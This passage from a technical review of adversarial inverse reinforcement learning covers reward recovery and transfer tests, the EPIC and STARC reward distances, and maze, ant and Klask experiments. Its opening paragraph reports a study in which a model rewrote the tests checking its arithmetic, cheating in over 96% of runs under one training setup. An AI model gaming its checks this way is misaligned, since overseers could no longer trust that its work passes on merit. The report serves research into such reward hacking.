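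In another experiment, the model could cheat by rewriting the tests that checked its arithmetic, and about 10% of the demonstrations did so. Models that trained on the tests alone, after supervised training on the demonstrations, cheated more than 96% of the time. With the discriminator, cheating rose around step 30 and then fell to about 1%. Damani and colleagues think that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that an output came from the model. This explains the fall, but an exact match to the demonstrations would have left cheating at about 10%, so divergence minimisation does not fully account for the result. They also say that their engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

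*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) applies AIRL's reward formula to individual tokens of a model's reasoning. The method averages the reward over the length of the answer and compares answers to the same question with each other. A constant added to every token's reward therefore cancels, which removes the bias towards long or short answers. The method also trains the discriminator for 250 steps before the model starts to learn.

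Their discriminator's positive examples include the model's own reasoning when it reaches the expert's answer, and its negative examples include expert reasoning with deliberate errors, because training it only to separate expert from model would mostly teach it to recognise style. This makes it closer to a classifier of correct reasoning than to GAIL's discriminator, so the theory of occupancy matching does not apply. The method also depends on comparing final answers, which for school mathematics is nearly the same as having an automatic check.

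Accuracy depended heavily on how often the reward was applied. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model answered 70.1% correctly after supervised training on the demonstrations. It answered 85.8% correctly when the discriminator scored only the last token of each answer, but only 38.4% when it scored every token. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the drop to the discriminator's errors on individual tokens, which add noise to the reward. The best of three scoring frequencies beat supervised training in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, though choosing the best frequency after seeing the results biases the comparison in the method's favor.

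In some of their runs, the learned reward rose, or the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50%, without a lasting improvement in the share of correct answers. In GAIL's theory, a discriminator that does no better than chance means that the learner has matched the expert, but in practice it may only mean that the discriminator has become worse. Distinguishing between these cases requires a measure of performance that was not used in training.

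## Testing whether a learned policy or reward transfers

The direct way to test a learned reward is to train a new policy on it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method. They point out that it can mislead, because a correct reward fails if the reinforcement learning algorithm cannot optimise it, and a wrong reward passes if its errors don't matter in the test environment. In their example, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A under either ranking, so nobody notices the error until A becomes unreachable.

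### A test procedure

A few extra training runs can separate most of these cases:

1. Freeze the reward. For AIRL, save g at several points near the end of training, from several independent runs, and set the policies aside.
2. Train a new policy from scratch on each saved reward in the original environment.
3. Do the same under the changed dynamics.
4. In both environments, train policies on the true reward with the same algorithm and the same number of steps.
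5. In both environments, run the policy from adversarial training unchanged, and a policy from behavioural cloning.
6. Score every policy by the true reward, and report the spread over reward-learning runs separately from the spread over policy-training runs.

Step 2 is worth doing even though adversarial training has already produced a good policy there, because the final reward may no longer be reliable in the states where a new policy starts.

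If the true reward gives a good policy in the original environment, the results can be read as follows:

| New policy, original dynamics | New policy, changed dynamics | True reward, changed dynamics | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| poor | poor | good | the reward is unusable even where AIRL learned it |
| good | poor | good | the reward depends on the old dynamics |
| good | poor | poor | the algorithm failed or the task became too hard, so the reward remains untested |
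| good | good | good | the reward transfers to this change |

The last row is interesting only if the unchanged policies do clearly worse, because otherwise the change was too mild to need a reward.

In the two-door example, the shaped reward, stored by state and action, belongs in the second row of the table. After the doors are swapped, a policy retrained on this reward does as badly as the unchanged policy.

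### Two distances between rewards

Retraining is slow and tests only the environments one thought to try. An alternative is to compare the learned reward directly with the true one. Simple subtraction does not work, because shaping and rescaling can give equivalent rewards very different values.

Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes the shaping. It replaces a reward R with

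C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,U,Y) − R(s,U,Y) − γR(X,U,Y)],

where X and Y are random states and U is a random action, all drawn independently. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, the first term falls by 1 and the term −R(s,U,Y) rises by 1, so the two cancel. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way, and the last term removes constants. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen "coverage distribution" of transitions. The distance is √((1−ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

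Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also take the dynamics into account. The simplest member starts from any fixed policy, such as choosing actions uniformly at random. It computes that policy's values V under each reward, and replaces the reward with

c(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s).

The comparison first converts each reward into a list of advantages, which measure how much better each action is than the policy's average. It then divides each list by its length (the square root of the sum of squares) to remove scale. Half the distance between the two resulting lists is between 0 and 1. Lists at right angles to each other score 0.71, although Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as typical.

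### The distances by hand

Under the random policy in the original two-door environment, the true reward gives V = 0 in S, 1 in A and −1 in B. The advantage of a is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and that of b is −0.9. Leaving A or B has an advantage of 0, since there is no alternative. Under the shaped reward, V is 0 everywhere and the advantages are again 0.9, −0.9, 0 and 0, so the STARC distance between the two rewards is 0.

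With the doors swapped, the true reward gives advantages of −0.9 for a and 0.9 for b. The stored shaped reward still gives 0.9 for a and −0.9 for b. Scaled to length 1, the two advantage vectors are (−0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0), which are 2 apart. Half of that is 1, the largest possible distance.

The same thing happens with the reward that wrongly gives 5 for being in S. With the original doors, its distance from the true reward is 0. If a third action lets the agent stay in S, the advantages of a, b and staying are 0.9, −0.9 and 0 under the true reward, while under the wrong reward they are −0.04, −1.84 and 1.88. The distance is then 0.51. So a STARC distance is informative about transfer only if one computes it with the new dynamics.

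EPIC does not use the dynamics directly, but the coverage distribution has a similar effect. If both actions are available everywhere and X, Y and U are uniform, the adjusted true reward is 0.9 times the reward of the next state, and the stored shaped reward is unchanged. The distance between them is 0 over transitions from the original doors, where they are perfectly correlated, and 1 over transitions from the swapped doors, where they are perfectly negatively correlated. Over all combinations of state, action and next state, including impossible ones, they are uncorrelated and the distance is 0.71.

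### What the distances guarantee

Gleave and colleagues bound how much return one loses under the true reward R by using the optimal policy for the learned reward:

loss ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ × (EPIC distance) / (1−γ).

Here ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K measures coverage. At every time step, a transition's probability under either optimal policy must be at most K times its probability in the coverage distribution. The bound holds for any dynamics that meet this condition. Coverage from the original doors alone fails the condition for the swapped doors, because it never includes going from S to B by action a. Uniform coverage of all 18 combinations meets it with K = 18. If ‖R‖ is the root mean square reward, 0.82, the bound is then about 2,350 times the distance. The largest possible loss is 9.47, so the bound is informative only for distances below 0.004.

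The STARC theorems apply to a single environment, but they are stronger there. The distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Whenever the learned reward ranks one policy at least as high as another, choosing it loses at most

U × (best return − worst return) × (STARC distance)

under the true reward, for some constant U. There is also a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant: some such choice really does lose that much. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. The theorems establish that the constants exist, not that they are close to 1.

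EPIC has no such lower bound. Skalse and colleagues show that it also has no upper bound relative to the range of achievable returns, because ‖R‖ includes rewards the agent cannot influence. Suppose the two-door rewards also include a bonus of 100 on sunny days, which occur half the time whatever the agent does. Two rewards that share this bonus but rank A and B in opposite orders have an EPIC distance of only 0.016 under uniform coverage. Their STARC distance is 1, because the bonus does not affect advantages.

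STARC ignores any change to the reward that leaves each action's expected reward the same under the assumed dynamics. For example, it ignores adding 10 for one outcome of a fair coin flip and subtracting 10 for the other, which is right as long as the coin stays fair. EPIC does not ignore such changes, so it can assign a nonzero distance to two rewards that are equivalent in the current environment but would differ in another.

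Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments and found that the STARC distance correlated better with the actual loss than EPIC did (0.856 against 0.778). In larger environments the distance has to be estimated, and the estimates can be poor. On Reacher, a simulated arm, a reward that differed from the true one only by shaping should have had a distance of 0. Its estimated distance was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The estimates ranked the three rewards correctly, but nobody could have concluded from 0.90 that the first was as good as the true reward.

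Both distances require the true reward, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. Without it, one can still compare rewards from several training runs. If two of them are 0.6 apart, at least one must be 0.3 or more from the true reward, by the triangle inequality. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the rewards are correct, since every run may have learned the same shaped reward.

### AIRL's maze and ant

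Fu and colleagues tested transfer on two continuous tasks. In the first, a point mass has to reach a goal by going around a wall, with the gap on the left during training and on the right in the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward led to policies that consistently reached the goal. Rewards that also depended on actions encouraged the old route, which was now blocked. GAIL's unchanged policy scored −29.9. The trajectory-level version of adversarial IRL scored −40.2 with an unrestricted reward and −41.8 with a state-only one.

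The second task is the ant with two disabled legs. The full results, averaged over five runs, were:

| Method | Disabled ant |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Trajectory version, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Trajectory version, unrestricted reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL, unchanged policy | −58.8 |

The original ant ran sideways. Under the new policy, trained on AIRL's reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, so the policy had not copied the old gait. Its performance was halfway between that of the unchanged GAIL policy and that of a policy trained on the true reward.

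AIRL's recovery theorem would predict that the gap closes completely, but its conditions probably did not all hold. The simulator is deterministic, as required, and Fu and colleagues state that the environments are decomposable. But the theory covers only finite state sets, nobody checked that the discriminator had reached its optimum, and the usual ant reward includes a penalty for large motor commands, which a state-only reward cannot represent. The trajectory version shows that a state-only reward is not enough by itself. It had already imitated poorly on the intact ant, so there was no reason to expect it to learn a good reward.

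Fu and colleagues made g a linear function of the state and used a neural network only for the shaping term h. This choice helps, though it is not part of the theorem. A linear g can reward moving forwards but can store few details of a particular gait. This resembles the transfer results that assume known features.

Restricting AIRL's learned reward to states roughly halved its score on HalfCheetah in ordinary imitation (891.9 against 1,839.8). The true reward's penalty on actions is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Such a penalty prevents a state-only discriminator from representing the expert's behaviour exactly, but the standard ant and swimmer rewards also penalise actions, and the state-only version lost only 12% and 2% on those tasks.

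### Repeating the maze and ant experiments

Other groups have repeated both tests while evaluating their own methods. State-only AIRL scored −8.07 on the maze and 175.5 on the ant in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and −8.87 and 111.7 in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Both papers therefore reproduce the basic result. But their ant scores differ by 64 points, while the reported spreads over five runs are only 27 and 18. Differences between implementations evidently affect the ant score more than random seeds do, and error bars over seeds do not capture them.

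Gleave and colleagues got a much worse result on the maze, and theirs is the only one of these studies to report step 2 of the procedure. They froze several rewards and trained new policies on each with nine seeds. Two of the rewards came from methods that receive more information than AIRL, one using direct reward labels and the other using comparisons between pairs of trajectories. They also built a deliberately misleading reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except for a larger reward near a false goal. The EPIC distances below use a coverage distribution that mixes expert and random behaviour.

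| Reward | EPIC distance | New policy, original maze | New policy, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, unrestricted | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

AIRL's rewards failed even in the maze where they were learned, so a change in dynamics cannot be the cause. But the policies AIRL trained alongside these rewards did well in that maze, scoring −5.4 and −5.1. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions those policies made, but not on those an untrained policy makes. This is the forgetting that Fu and colleagues had warned about. The recovery theorem does not rule it out, because the theorem assumes a discriminator that is optimal in every state.

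It is less clear why the other groups' rewards worked. Gleave and colleagues used a neural network for g instead of a linear function and trained AIRL for 1 million steps. Zhang and colleagues treat the reward on this maze as fully learned only after 4 million steps. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, since Gleave and colleagues kept the best of five AIRL runs.

Mirage's EPIC distance depends heavily on which transitions are used to compute it. With transitions from random behaviour alone, the distance was 0.02, lower than that of any learned reward, because a random agent rarely gets near the false goal. With expert transitions alone, it was almost exactly 0. Retraining can also miss the problem if the new policies never find the false goal. EPIC is much faster than retraining, though. On a simpler task, a quick version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies for the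 same rewards would have taken about four hours.

### Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm

Zhang and colleagues trained policies with either PPO, which uses only fresh data, or SAC, which reuses old data. They varied this choice both while AIRL learned the reward and when a new policy learned from that reward. They tested five transfers with five seeds each. Three were between mazes with different walls, and two were from the normal ant to one with disabled legs or one with legs twice as long. Their controls included a cloned policy run unchanged, a random policy, and SAC trained on the true reward.

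Learning the reward with PPO and the new policy with SAC worked best, coming close to training on the true reward in all five transfers. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm used them. The earlier paper also tested six saved rewards per task from the last part of training, and all of them transferred well, so the result did not depend on picking one good saved reward.

When Zhang and colleagues trained new policies, a reward that proved good with SAC could look mediocre with PPO, which is an example of a false failure. However, they trained only SAC on the true reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much of PPO's shortfall was due to the learned reward and how much to PPO itself.

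The theorems don't predict any of this because they assume training reaches the optimum, whichever algorithm it uses. Likely causes are SAC's extra entropy bonus and, if the discriminator trains on old samples, the distortion from those samples. In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a version of AIRL that also reuses old data similarly failed to relearn a policy on the altered ant. The paper suggests that the particular leg sizes in the original experiment may have made relearning easier.

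The same experiments contradict the earlier paper's claim that a good policy guarantees a good reward. On four ordinary imitation tasks, AIRL with SAC learned faster than AIRL with PPO and came close to the expert, yet its rewards were the ones that failed to transfer.

Anyone who repeats this work should check which function they transfer. The theory is about g, but the printed algorithm transfers AIRL's training reward, log D − log(1−D), which is zero everywhere after perfect training.

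### Overfitting to the demonstrations

A learned reward may fail in new situations even if the dynamics stay the same. *BC-IRL* (2023) finds that earlier IRL methods overfit because they learn to give high reward around the demonstrations. Suppose every demonstration crosses a room along the same line. A reward of 1 on the line and 0 elsewhere explains them well, but it gives no guidance to an agent that starts in a corner. A reward that rises towards the goal would explain the same demonstrations and also guide that agent.

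The method in *BC-IRL* adjusts a reward so that a policy trained on it matches the demonstrations more closely. In the harder generalisation tests, its success rate was more than double that of the IRL methods it was compared with. No theorem discussed so far guarantees this improvement, but the theory does allow learned rewards to generalise poorly, because demonstrations don't constrain the reward at all in states the expert never visits. The recovery theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the expert's choices are known in every state.

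*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (2020) distinguishes traditional imitation learning from "robust" imitation, where the learner must cope with conditions that differ from those of the demonstrations. Occupancy-matching guarantees apply only to the traditional kind, so a GAIL policy could meet them and still fail every robust test.

### A discriminator that ranks correctly but teaches little

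A reward can also rank situations correctly but be of little use for training. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) trained GAIL on Klask, a table-top game in which each player moves a peg to knock a ball into the other's goal. The GAIL policy played badly. It mostly drifted to the centre and waited, and about 20% of its episodes ended with a peg in a goal, which loses the point, compared with 16% for a cloned policy.

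They then tested the discriminator on expert situations, changing only the distance between peg and ball. Its score fell steadily as the distance grew, with a rank correlation of −1. It had learned to associate expert play with staying close to the ball, which is also a feature of the hand-written reward used to train the expert. But its output moved only between 0.50 and 0.52 over the whole range, which GAIL's reward formula turns into a difference of about 0.05 per step. If only distance affected the reward, this difference would be enough in principle, because rescaling a reward does not change the best policy. In practice, noise or an entropy bonus can easily outweigh it, and a rank correlation cannot detect this problem.

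Sohm and colleagues do not claim that the narrow range caused the bad play, because the experiment had another flaw. The expert never commanded more than 0.2 metres per second, while the GAIL policy could command up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. If the discriminator received these commands as input, an ideal discriminator could have told the two apart almost perfectly by speed alone. The actual discriminator was right only 55–60% of the time, and the training procedure froze it whenever its accuracy on the learner's data exceeded 75%. GAIL's guarantee assumes an ideal discriminator, so it did not apply, and an output near ½ was not evidence that the learner had matched the expert.

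The study tested transfer for behavioural cloning but not for GAIL. A policy cloned from 5 million simulated steps ran unchanged on the physical robot against a human. It went for the ball 31% less often than the simulated expert's policy on the same robot, and took longer to return to the ball after losing contact, much as its behaviour in simulation had suggested. For the same command, the real peg moved at about half its simulated speed. Under the bound for moving a finished policy, this is close to the largest possible change in dynamics, because the simulated and real next states hardly overlap. The bound therefore guarantees nothing here, although the policy still played recognisably the same game.
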